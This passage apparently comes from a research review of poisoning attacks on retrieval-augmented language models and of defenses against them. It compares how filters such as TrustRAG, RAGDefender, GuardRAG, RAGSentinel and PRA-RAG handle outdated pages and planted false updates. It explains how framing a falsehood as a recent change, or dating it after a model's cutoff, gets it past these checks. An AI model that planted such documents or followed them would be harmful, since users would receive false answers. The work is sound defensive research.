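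Some of the answers were hard to classify. Two doctoral students labeled 200 of them as current, outdated or unclear, and initially agreed on 76%. After an adjudicator settled their disagreements, the automatic grader matched the final labels on 92.5% of the answers.

Ahmed and colleagues also gave six models the up-to-date document for each of the 87 medical questions. No correct answer became wrong, and every model gave the current answer to at least 86 questions. The up-to-date document corrected 184 of the 186 answers that had been wrong or unclear without a document (97% to 100%, depending on the model). This approximates how often models without a defense accept an update, although some of those 186 answers may have been vague rather than outdated.

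This test also instructed the models to follow the document, so the 97–100% should be compared with the medical poisoning rates of 66% to 91%, not with the 30% and 37% from the neutral prompt. With that instruction, the models followed nearly all the true documents and most of the outdated ones. There was no matching test of up-to-date documents under the neutral prompt, so it is unclear whether that prompt makes models better at telling true documents from outdated ones or just less willing to follow any document.

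### When the date of the question changes

An outdated document and an up-to-date one differ in content as well as age, so a model may prefer one for reasons unrelated to time. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show exactly when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave four models the same old document, question, answer options and instructions twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. On one date the guidance was still in force, and on the other it had been replaced.

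Let $R_m(1)$ be the share of questions to which the model gives the old answer while the guidance is in force, and $R_m(0)$ the share after its replacement. The measure of success is the gap

$$G_m = R_m(1) - R_m(0)$$

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two other versions, the prompt included the date when the old guidance had stopped applying, in a sentence or in a small table.

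| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B made 6 of the 50 required switches and Llama 3.1 70B made 7. With an explicit end date, Qwen made all 50, whether the date was given in a sentence or a table. Llama made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The smaller models improved much less.

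A model can get a low score by following the old document on both dates, or by already knowing the current guidance and giving it on both. The score does not distinguish these cases, but in both the model failed to use the date to decide whether the document applied.

The near-perfect scores are impressive but show a fairly narrow ability, because once the prompt gives an end date, the model only has to check whether one date comes after another. Ahmed and colleagues found signs of this inside the two large models. They took the internal state at the question's date from the prompt where the guidance was in force and copied it into the other prompt, which transferred almost the whole preference for the old answer. The attention components involved also contributed to ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. This analysis covers 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already switched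 correctly on them.

An old page cannot give the end date of its own guidance, because its writer did not know when the guidance would change. The date has to come from another source, such as a court, a regulator or the document that announces the change. A system that can't tell whether the announcement is real can't rely on the end date it gives. The experiment did not test false end dates, but the large models followed the dates they were given almost perfectly, which suggests that they would have followed false ones too.

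Suspecting that a document is old doesn't help a model much either. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Of 53 questions it could answer from memory, it still answered 35 wrongly or unclearly after reading the outdated document and being told to follow it. Qwen2.5 7B labeled most of the outdated documents as uncertain and then followed them about as often.

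### Ranking documents by date

A system can filter out old documents before the model reads them, instead of leaving the decision to the model. In an idealized test, Ahmed and colleagues gave every document its correct date and used a rule that always preferred the newer document. Poisoning fell from 16 of 66 questions to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model.

They then built a more realistic test, with one up-to-date and two outdated documents for each question in a shared index. A re-ranker, a step that reorders search results, scored the top four documents:

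$$\text{score} = \frac{C + D}{2} + \frac{B}{10}$$

Here $C$ is the similarity between the document and the question. The recency term $D$ runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and $B$ is 1 if the text states that it replaces earlier guidance and 0 otherwise.

With correct dates, this lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Poisoning still stayed between 53% and 61%, probably because the formula favors recent documents only slightly. If the index ran from 1990 to 2026, a document from 2024 would have a recency advantage of only 4/36, or 0.11, over one from 2020, so an old document whose wording was slightly closer to the query would still rank higher.

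A heavier weight on recency would correct this but make the system depend more on the dates. Without dates, the changes ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.1-point rise, and none were significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the up-to-date document in any field, which was worse than ordinary search. The bonus for text that contains a claim to replace earlier guidance carries a similar risk, since planted text can contain the same claim.

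*HoH* tests search on a larger scale. It uses language models to turn factual changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia into 96,124 questions with current and outdated answers. For the basketball player Russell Westbrook's move from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets, for example, the dataset records both clubs and the sentences that named them. Its search engine holds 219,463 documents, including old versions of Wikipedia articles.

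Keyword search alone returned an outdated document among the first five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. The change therefore removed the current document from the top five for about one question in six. Embedding models were no better at telling outdated documents from current ones. Those that found more of the current passages also found more of the outdated ones.

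Outdated documents may be harder to tell from current ones in *HoH* than on the open web. In *HoH* they are earlier versions of the same article, so they differ little from the current version, whereas outdated web pages come from many sources. TrustRAG's clustering stage removes near-identical texts, so it might discard the current version along with the old one.

The developers also put the "trust the newer text" rule in the prompt, giving the model today's date and each passage's last modification date and telling it to prioritize the most current information. Adding one outdated passage to a correct one still hurt the model's performance a lot. In both conditions in the table, the model also had one irrelevant passage.

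| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 81.1% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 66.9% | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model gave no answer. Increasing the number of irrelevant passages from one to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by less than one point. The models did more harm when the search returned only outdated passages than when it returned nothing useful, because they confidently gave the old answer instead of declining.

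Sorting the passages by date helped some models and hurt others. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when the newest came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newest last, answering 70% correctly compared with 42% when it came first. Vu and colleagues' FreshPrompt puts the newest result last, which would help Qwen and hurt Llama. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to passage order, but a developer who relies on date order would have to test it on each model.

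### What a prior check does with old pages

Outdated documents are a strong reason to check retrieved text against the model's own knowledge, as long as that knowledge is current. If a model knows the new medical guidance and the retriever returns the old version, the contradiction justifies discarding the document. Every poisoned answer that Ahmed and colleagues counted was of this kind, so always keeping the model's own answer would have prevented all of them.

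When the model's memory is outdated, checking documents against it keeps the old page, which agrees with the memory, and removes the true update, which contradicts it.

The medical results allow a rough estimate of the balance. Consider a strict check that always keeps the model's own answer when a document contradicts it. Out of 87 questions, let $M$ be the number the model gets right from memory, $O$ the number it gets right after reading the outdated document, and $U$ the number it gets right after reading the up-to-date one. The strict check always yields $M$ correct answers. Without the check, the system gets $O$ or $U$, depending on which document the retriever finds. If a share $q$ of the retrieved documents is outdated, the check does better when

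$$q > \frac{U - M}{U - O}$$

The table assumes that an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer.

| Model | Right from memory ($M$) | Right with outdated document ($O$) | Right with up-to-date document ($U$) | Break-even share of outdated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 | 12 | 86 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55 | 8 | 87 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 6 | 87 | 28% |

The check is more useful when the model knows more of the current answers. If GPT-5.5 were given the same 87 questions and an up-to-date document would correct its remaining four errors, its break-even share would be only about 5%. But that advantage shrinks as the model ages, because $M$ falls with every change in the guidance. A check that an operator found helpful when the model was new could be harmful a year later.

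The break-even shares also depend on the prompt. These counts come from the test in which the model was told to follow the document. Under the neutral prompt, the outdated document flipped only 19 of Qwen2.5 7B's 51 correct answers. If an up-to-date document helped as much under the neutral prompt as it did with the instruction, the break-even share would rise from 47% to 65%.

A search often returns both old and new pages, and the check then affects how many texts support each value. Suppose the retriever finds two pages with the old value and two with the new one. If the model's memory is outdated and the system adds it as a fifth text, as TrustRAG does, the old value has a majority of three to two. Astute RAG's ranking, which considers how many sources agree, would also tend to favor the old value. If old pages already outnumber new ones, the memory passage increases their majority.

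A model's memory supports an old page less than it appears to, because models learn most facts from the web and both may derive from the same report. Their agreement shows that the claim was once widespread, but it doesn't show that the claim is still true.

A check can also remove some outdated pages and keep others. *HoH* includes the number of NBA teams that Westbrook has played for, which went from four to five to six. A model that learned "five" would correctly reject a page that says four, but it would also reject the newest page, which says six, and accept the outdated page that says five. A true update therefore competes mainly with pages from around the time of the model's training, which a prior check is least able to remove.

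### False answers presented as recent changes

Attackers can present a false answer as a recent change, so that genuine pages contradicting it seem outdated. The usual remedy for old pages is to prefer newer information, but in this case that may lead a system to accept the false answer.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured how much this framing helps. He planted one text per question and tested the same false answers in two forms, as a plain statement and as an update. The 921 questions came from Natural Questions, and GPT-5 mini answered them in four designs:

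- Plain RAG puts ten retrieved passages in one prompt.
- Agentic RAG lets the model run its own searches and decide when it has enough evidence.
- The recursive design gives the model every passage from the relevant articles, typically about 2,600, and lets it write code to inspect and compare them.
- In the debate design, a separate copy of the model reads each passage, and the copies then discuss their answers.

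The table gives attack success rates for questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which the planted text reached the model.

| Design | False answer stated plainly | False answer presented as an update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |

The update framing raised the attack's success rate by 33 percentage points against plain RAG and by 29 against agentic RAG. With this framing, the attack on agentic RAG succeeded nearly three times as often as it had with a plain falsehood, though still much less often than the attack on plain RAG. Framing is probably not the only cause, because the two kinds of text differed in other ways. The retriever also found the plain falsehoods less often, so the two columns cover somewhat different questions. The paper has a single author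 and tests one answering model.

The debate design was almost unaffected by the framing, perhaps because each copy of the model reads only one passage and so can't directly compare a claimed update with the older pages. But it was not a good defense, because it answered only 56.6% of questions correctly without any attack, compared with about 92% for the other three designs.

The recursive design did best overall. Korn could not determine whether this was because it compares passages more carefully or because one planted text among 2,600 passages has little influence. If the number of passages is the reason, a single true news report of a change would have just as little influence.

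None of these designs includes an explicit prior check. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, tested one that does. Their defense never lets the part of the system that writes the answer read the retrieved text. One agent extracts the factual claims from each document, another compares the claims across sources, and a third decides whether the surviving claims are enough to answer the question. The comparison gives each claim $c$ a risk score

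$$R(c) = I(c)\,\big(1 - S(c)\big)$$

where $S(c)$ is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with $c$, and $I(c)$ is how much the answer changes when the system removes $c$. The system rejects a claim if its score exceeds 0.65.

This comparison failed when five planted documents for each question presented a false answer as a correction, because the planted documents agreed with one another. Yu and colleagues therefore added a plausibility check that draws on the model's own knowledge. With it, the attack success rate fell from 62% without a defense to 26% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 10% to 0% on Natural Questions. The rate on SciFact had been 2% against a different attack that didn't present false answers as updates.

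Each rate covers only 50 questions, and the results varied between samples. Still, the difference between the two sets fits what a prior check should do. Natural Questions covers general facts that the model probably remembers well. Fewer people write about the specialized findings in SciFact, so the model's memory of them is a weaker guide. Yu and colleagues give the same explanation for the result on Natural Questions.

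Both question sets are static, so every claimed correction in the test was false. The 0% result on Natural Questions shows that the check stops false updates to facts the model knows. The test did not measure how many true updates the check would also stop.

The defense also refuses many questions it could have answered. Without an attack, it answered an average of 60% of questions across five sets, and only 40% on HotpotQA. Its answers were more often correct than those of plain RAG, but because of the refusals it answered slightly fewer questions correctly overall, about 49% against 53%. When a fact has changed, refusing at least avoids presenting the old value as current.

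Even without the plausibility check, the risk score works against a true update that only one document reports. Suppose one of ten passages names PayPal's new chief executive and the other nine name the old one. No other document supports the new name, so $S = 0$ and the risk equals $I$. If that passage substantially changes the answer, $I$ is high and the system rejects the claim. If it doesn't change the answer, the system keeps the old name. The update could get through only if the system underestimated the passage's influence, which is possible because Yu and colleagues measure influence by comparing embeddings, and two answers that differ in one name can have similar embeddings.

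## Ways to accept real changes and still reject planted ones

A check against the model's own knowledge can receive the same inputs for a real change and an invented one, so a remedy has to add information, such as a date or a source, or use something other than the model's memory as evidence. This section describes six approaches. Published tests cover some of them, but none of these tests pairs true changes with equally plausible false ones.

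### Limiting the check to facts that do not change

The system can first estimate whether the answer to a question is likely to change, and run the prior check only if it isn't. This follows from the earlier arithmetic, where a document that contradicts the model's memory is probably false if the fact almost never changes, but probably true if the fact is a price.

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduces EG-E5, a small text encoder that reads only the question and classifies it as evergreen, meaning its answer stays the same over time, or mutable. The paper's dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages. Trained linguists labeled questions that people had asked an AI chat assistant, and the team added 1,449 generated ones.

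On the 1,270 test questions, EG-E5 had an average weighted F1 of 0.906. This score runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms in each class. Random guessing scored 0.637. Large language models with ten worked examples in the prompt scored lower than EG-E5, with 0.875 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.807 for GPT-4.1. EG-E5 scored 0.848 on FreshQA's questions, but that may be slightly high because Pletenev and colleagues had used those questions to choose among versions of the classifier.

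The system needs little computing because it runs one small model once per question. All the experiments in the paper took about 40 hours on one or two graphics processors. A model's own uncertainty is not a good substitute. Across 11 models, its correlation with whether a question was evergreen was only 0.17 to 0.35, so a model may be confident even when the answer to the question changes over time.

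If the classifier mistakes a changing fact for a fixed one, the check stays on and may reject a true update. The opposite mistake, which Pletenev and colleagues found twice as often, removes protection the system could have used. If accuracy is close to the F1 score, the classifier misjudges about one question in ten, and the error that can block true updates affects about 3% of questions.

Officeholders and prices are easy cases because they clearly change, but records are harder. EG-E5 sometimes treated changeable superlatives as fixed, as with "What is the most popular social network in the world?", and sometimes treated fixed ones as changeable, as with the length of the shortest war in history.

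The evergreen label can mislead a defense when a question is about recent news. "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?" counts as evergreen because the answer will not change again, but the answer can't be in the training data of a model trained in 2023. EG-E5 labeled the question mutable, which was an error in the test but would be the right decision for a defense. A system that followed the labels strictly would also need to check whether the event happened after the model's cutoff.

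If the system skips the check for mutable questions, it answers them with plain RAG, and attackers can target those questions. The classifier marked 18% of a sample from Natural Questions as mutable and 6% of one from TriviaQA. An assistant that mostly answers questions about staff, prices and schedules would lose most of its protection. Pletenev and colleagues did not test EG-E5 inside a defense against planted documents, so they did not measure this loss.

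A yes-or-no label also doesn't account for the time since the cutoff. With an estimated yearly rate of change, the system could calculate the chance that a fact has changed since then and set the strictness of the check accordingly.

### Dating the memory

A developer can keep the check on and add to each memory passage the time it describes. For example, "Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal" becomes "Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal in mid-2025", and the prompt gives today's date.

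Suppose the memory gives the value $m$ at the cutoff $T$, and a document gives the value $v$ from a starting date $s$. The two conflict only if

$$v \neq m \quad \text{and} \quad s \le T$$

PayPal's announcement gives March 1, 2026 as the starting date, so it does not conflict with the knowledge of a model whose training data ends in mid-2025. A planted text saying that Tim Cook has headed OpenAI since 2024 does conflict with that model's knowledge, which would include Sam Altman holding the job after that date. The same text would pass a check by GPT-4, which has a cutoff of April 2023. An attacker can get past either model by writing a later date.

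This remedy works for all four kinds of fact. The model's belief that no invasion of Venezuela had happened becomes a statement about the period before its cutoff, so a report from January 2026 does not contradict it. A remembered share price becomes an old price. A remembered record still rules out claims that the current record is worse.

The choice of $T$ matters because stated cutoffs are unreliable. Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of dated financial facts ended about two and a half years before its stated cutoff. If a developer used the stated date for such facts, the check would reject true changes from those years. An earlier $T$ would admit them, along with more false claims. Many documents, such as the planted text about the San Jose Sharks, also don't say when the claimed fact began, so the developer has to decide whether to use the page's publication date or treat the claim as undated.

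Researchers have tested parts of this remedy. Dates in the prompt helped GPT-3 slightly on RealTimeQA and helped base models prefer the newer of two officeholders. But large models reliably recognized expired guidance only when the prompt gave its end date. This suggests a program should compare the dates, or the prompt should spell out the rule. None of these experiments put a dated memory passage into a prior check, so its effect on true and planted updates is only inferred.

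### Judging the source

A system can also consider a claim's source. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) designed a defense for web search that uses the search engine's ranking as a sign of reliability. They argue that because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate rankings, an attacker will find it harder to reach first place than tenth.

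ReliabilityRAG has the language model answer the question from each document separately and drops documents that produce "I don't know". A second model, trained to detect contradictions, compares each pair of answers. The defense then finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. In the paper's example, documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, as are 1, 2 and 5, and the system answers from 1, 2 and 3.

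Rank therefore only breaks ties in this version. Shen and colleagues prove that with a perfect contradiction detector, the method keeps exactly the genuine documents whenever fewer than half are planted. In simulations with a detector that made mistakes, it stayed reliable with up to about three planted documents out of ten. The proof assumes that genuine documents agree, but old and new genuine pages disagree after a fact changes. Four old pages naming Chriss would outvote one announcement naming Lores, even if the announcement ranked first. With two pages on each side, the method would keep the side that includes the top-ranked page.

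For longer result lists, Shen and colleagues use rank more directly by drawing 20 pairs of documents from the top 50, with each document 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one above it. They then look for the largest consistent set of answers from these pairs. The first document has about a 10% chance of being picked in each of a pair's two draws, so it appears in about four of the 20 pairs. The fiftieth almost never appears. A single true report would therefore have limited influence even in first place, and usually none if it ranked near the bottom.

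Shen and colleagues tested the ten-document version on 100 RealTimeQA questions, with passages from Google Search. Each cell shows accuracy in percent with no attack, then with a planted falsehood in first place, then with one in tenth place:

| Model | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64 / 43 / 17 | 43 / 24 / 33 | 70 / 70 / 70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 51 / 42 | 66 / 36 / 31 | 70 / 67 / 68 |
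| GPT-4o-mini | 77 / 45 / 55 | 60 / 39 / 54 | 76 / 70 / 76 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing without an attack and held up well under one. The middle column is relevant to prior checks because Astute RAG consults the model's memory. Without an attack, it scored 21 points below plain RAG with Mistral and 17 points below with GPT-4o-mini. When a planted falsehood ranked first, it did worse than plain RAG with all three models. On TriviaQA, where the models' memory is more reliable, it beat plain RAG under the same attack with all three.

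This fits the argument that consulting memory helps with stable facts and hurts with news. It doesn't prove that argument, because the RealTimeQA sample is small, Astute RAG's other steps may also have failed, and Llama lost no accuracy when there was no attack. GPT-4o-mini may also have learned some of the answers in training, since the questions date from 2023 or earlier. Most of the questions are about events, so the test doesn't show what happens when old pages outnumber new ones.

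The benefit of rank disappears if an attacker's document reaches the top. In the 50-document version with Mistral, an injected instruction succeeded on about 22% of RealTimeQA questions when it ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG and Astute RAG both did better against the top-ranked attack.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, score each source directly. They argue that judging documents by the model's internal knowledge defeats the purpose of RAG, which is to make up for gaps in that knowledge. Their system, RA-RAG, retrieves documents separately from each source, produces an answer for each source and takes a weighted vote:

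$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{u} \sum_{i} v_i\, \mathbb{I}(\hat{y}_i = u)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer from source $i$ and $v_i$ is its weight. To set the weights without human fact-checkers, RA-RAG asks every source a set of test questions and treats the majority answer as correct. If source $i$ agrees with that answer on a share $w_i$ of the questions it can answer, its weight becomes $v_i = N w_i - 1$, where $N$ is the number of sources. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

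By default, RA-RAG consults the four most reliable sources with relevant information. Suppose there are nine sources, and a news agency with $w = 0.9$ gives the correct new name, Lores, while three others give the old name, Chriss. The agency has a weight of 7.1. If the others each have $w = 0.3$, their combined weight is 5.1 and RA-RAG picks Lores. If they each have $w = 0.5$, their combined weight is 10.5 and it picks Chriss.

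Estimating reliability can penalize sources that report changes early. If the test questions include a fact that has just changed, the first source to publish the new value disagrees with the majority and loses weight, while slower sources gain weight. An operator could avoid this by using only settled facts, but then the score would measure accuracy and not how quickly a source reports changes. Hwang and colleagues tested answer accuracy with simulated sources on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. These datasets are static, so the results do not show how large this effect is.

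Trustworthy sources can also have old pages. The outdated page that led GPT-5.6 Luna to name Chriss came from PayPal's own site. An attacker who edits a page on a trusted site also gains that site's weight, although an attacker with a new website starts with little.

Voting on answers is difficult when the answer is a price. If ten pages give ten different share prices and the detector treats them all as contradictions, the largest consistent set contains one document, and ReliabilityRAG uses the top-ranked page. This works if that page has a live quote, but two planted pages that agree on a false price would form a larger set and be chosen instead. By contrast, when a record is broken or an officeholder changes, the new value loses the vote until enough pages report it.

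### Judging the shape of the retrieved set

Some defenses, including TrustRAG's clustering stage, ignore both sources and memory and look for unusual patterns among the retrieved documents.

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, present RAGDefender, which divides the passages into two clusters and has to decide which one is suspicious. For questions that one passage can answer, it finds the highest-scoring terms across the passages and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. If $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller cluster and $|R|$ the number of passages, the estimated number of planted passages is

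$$N_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} n_{\min} & \text{if at most half of the passages share the key terms} \\ |R| - n_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It then removes about that many passages, choosing those most similar to others in the set. When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones by four to one on Natural Questions, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate with Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG cut it to 69%. RAGDefender needs no extra language model calls and ran about 12 times faster than RobustRAG.

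Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten documents instead of five and merge near-duplicates, keeping the higher-ranked copy when the cosine similarity is at least 0.98. They group the rest by similarity and score each cluster $C$ of three or more documents:

$$S(C) = r \cdot \log(|C|+1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r$ is the cluster's similarity to the question, $\sigma$ is the average distance of its documents from its center, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score, or nothing if no cluster has three documents. Against five PoisonedRAG texts per question, the average attack success rate across six models was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. The filter also removed 3% to 10% of the genuine documents.

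*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for outliers instead of clusters. A separate language model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the system measures how each document changes the model's internal state. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the topic, and finds a central point for the remaining changes. It keeps the documents nearest to that point, up to half of the retrieved set. Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every planted document if planted ones are fewer than half and clearly separated from genuine ones.

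RAGSentinel argues that a false claim leaves a trace in a separate model's internal state that an attacker cannot easily remove by rewording. If that model has learned the old value of a fact, a true new value might leave a similar trace. RAGSentinel does not ask for an answer from memory, but what the model learned could still influence its results. This is an inference, and the comparison with the other documents may matter much more.

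A cluster-based filter will miss a single planted text, because one text cannot form a cluster. RAGSentinel can catch a lone planted text, but not planted texts that form a majority. Cluster-based filters also risk rejecting genuine price-quote pages, which often use nearly the same wording with different numbers.

### Syndicated news

Breaking news often starts with one agency report that many outlets publish unchanged or with small edits. A search may then return several near-identical texts that support a claim absent from older pages, as with reprints of PayPal's press release. A group of planted texts forms the same pattern.

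The likely effects below follow from how each filter works. They are inferences, since the published results described above come from static question sets.

| Filter | One true report among older pages | Several near-identical reprints | True reports in most results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG's clustering stage | Keeps it | May remove all of them | Keeps them if their wording differs enough |
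| GuardRAG | Keeps it | Merges exact copies, but may remove three or more edited ones | May remove the tightest group |
| RAGDefender | Usually keeps it | May remove them | May remove the majority |
| RAGSentinel | Probably drops it as an outlier | Probably drops them while they are a minority | Keeps some and drops older pages |

Suppose eight of ten results report the capture of Nicolás Maduro and two are older pages that describe him as president. If the eight share most of the key terms, RAGDefender's rule estimates that eight passages are planted. It could then remove the reports and keep the two older pages.

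GuardRAG's merging step helps most with word-for-word copies. If three outlets each add a local paragraph to the same article or shorten its ending, their versions could fall below the 0.98 threshold but remain close enough to form a cluster. Such a cluster is small, compact and highly relevant, so it could receive the highest score.

The filters also fail at different times. RAGSentinel may reject a true update when only one page reports it, and a cluster-based filter may reject it a few hours later when many outlets have copied the report. A system that used both could reject it at each stage, even though neither filter checks documents against the model's memory.

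A gentler rule would keep one document from each tight cluster instead of removing the whole group. One copy of a true report would then remain, and five planted texts would count as one. But one planted text can be enough, as the PoisonedRAG results showed. The system could also check whether the copies come from established outlets.

### Provable aggregation

Some defenses provably limit how much a few planted documents can change the result. RobustRAG does this by voting on answers, and *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does it with groups of documents. By default, PRA-RAG retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group as a point in embedding space and finds the smallest ball, centered on one of these points, that contains more than half of them. It then averages the embeddings of the three documents in the group at the ball's center,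 giving more weight to those closer to the question, and passes the result to the language model.

The guarantee requires groups without a planted document to be in the majority. If the system retrieves $K$ documents, forms groups of $n$ and faces $\varepsilon$ planted documents, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

With eight documents and groups of three, one planted document leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. The guarantee therefore covers one planted document out of eight, two out of twelve or three out of sixteen.

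The same count works against a true change. If only one of the eight documents reports that Lores has taken over, the method limits its effect as it would a planted document's. Groups made up entirely of updated documents become a majority only when at least seven of the eight report the change. With two to six updated documents, neither the all-old groups nor the all-updated groups are a majority.

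Early news coverage may include too few documents for the method to work. The method requires $2n < K$, so groups of three need at least seven documents. With three documents, the system can use groups of one and tolerate one planted document. One or two documents are too few for any group size. The method counts every reprint as a separate document, so reprints raise the count without adding independent evidence.

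In tests with Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, PRA-RAG scored 60% without an attack, compared with 61% for plain RAG and 65% for TrustRAG. Under a PoisonedRAG attack, PRA-RAG scored 62% with an attack success rate of 1%, while plain RAG scored 26% with an attack success rate of 46%. PRA-RAG reduced accuracy without an attack more in other cases, such as from 67% to 53% with Vicuna 7B on the same questions. The paper also gives two different scores for Mistral on HotpotQA without an attack, 38% and 49%, so small differences in its results deserve little weight.

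PRA-RAG was also tested against CorruptRAG, an attack whose texts describe the right answer as outdated and present a false one as the latest. Across six models and three question sets, the attack succeeded 0% to 6% of the time. This shows that counting can block false claims of change, but every claimed change in the test was false, and the method would treat a lone true report in much the same way.

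The proof limits how far an answer's embedding can move, but it does not guarantee that the answer is correct. For Mistral on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the certified limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, where 90 degrees means no similarity in direction. Two sentences that differ only in a chief executive's name can be much closer than that. Prices and records have the same problem, since a small change in a number can make an answer wrong while barely moving its embedding.

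### Showing the conflict or declining to answer

A system can report both values instead of choosing one. For the PayPal question, it could reply that the company's announcement of February 3, 2026 names Enrique Lores as chief executive from March 1, while older pages name Alex Chriss. The user can then see which claim is newer and check its source. The system can use the model's memory as a reason to show the conflict without using it to choose the answer.

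Astute RAG already separates and scores conflicting claims. A developer could have it show the two best-supported claims with their dates, but would first have to change its prompts to record the dates.

Declining to answer is simpler but costs more. Suppose a system reads one document per question and abstains whenever it contradicts the model's memory. With the earlier assumptions of 1% planted documents, and 90% of honest documents reporting a change once it has happened, the share of questions it would refuse is

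$$(1-p)\,c\,a + p$$

This comes to about 1% for a fact that almost never changes, 8% for a chief executive eight months after the cutoff, and 90% for a price. For the chief executive, about seven of every eight refusals would withhold a true update. If a single contradicting document were enough to trigger a refusal, the system would refuse more often when it retrieved several documents per question.

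In tests, Cordon-MAS refused often, which slightly reduced the number of correct answers even without an attack. It also abstained for reasons other than conflicts with memory, so the results don't isolate the effect of abstaining over those conflicts.

A better rule would abstain only when the system is likely to be wrong, but the kind of question is not enough to predict this. Pletenev and colleagues used the evergreen score alone to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B's own answers were correct. The predictions scored 0.47 to 0.52 across six question sets, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the evergreen score to measures of the model's uncertainty helped in many settings, usually slightly.

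Showing both values works best for officeholders and records, where the old value gives useful context. For news, the reply should cite the reports and state that the model's knowledge ends before the reported events, without presenting "it did not happen" as a rival account. Remembered prices are of little use, so the system should give the retrieved price with its time and mention a conflict only if two sources disagree about the price at the same moment.

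A reply with two values still shows the user the attacker's claim, which may be all that an attacker promoting a product wants. Software that needs a single value can't use such a reply. It is also hard to score, because string matching would count both values and FreshQA requires one definite answer.

### The six remedies compared

The table combines measured behavior with the inferences above. "Still accepts" means that a planted document can determine the answer, except in the last row.

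| Remedy | What it needs | True changes it may still reject | Planted documents it still accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the check by kind of fact | A question classifier | New records and events that it takes for settled facts | Most false answers to questions it marks as changeable |
| Date the memory | A realistic cutoff and dated claims | Changes between the model's effective cutoff and the date the developer uses | Plausible changes dated after the cutoff |
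| Judge the source | Search ranks or reliability scores | Early reports that many old pages contradict | Falsehoods on trusted or top-ranked pages |
| Judge the shape of the set | Embeddings or a separate model | Reprinted news for cluster filters, lone reports for RAGSentinel | Lone texts for cluster filters, a planted majority for RAGSentinel |
| Provable aggregation | Enough documents, with few planted | Changes that only one or two documents report | Planted texts beyond the proven limit |
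| Show the conflict or abstain | A way to detect conflicts, and a reader who can judge them | None if it shows both values, many if it abstains | Claims that nothing contradicts; others appear beside the rival value |
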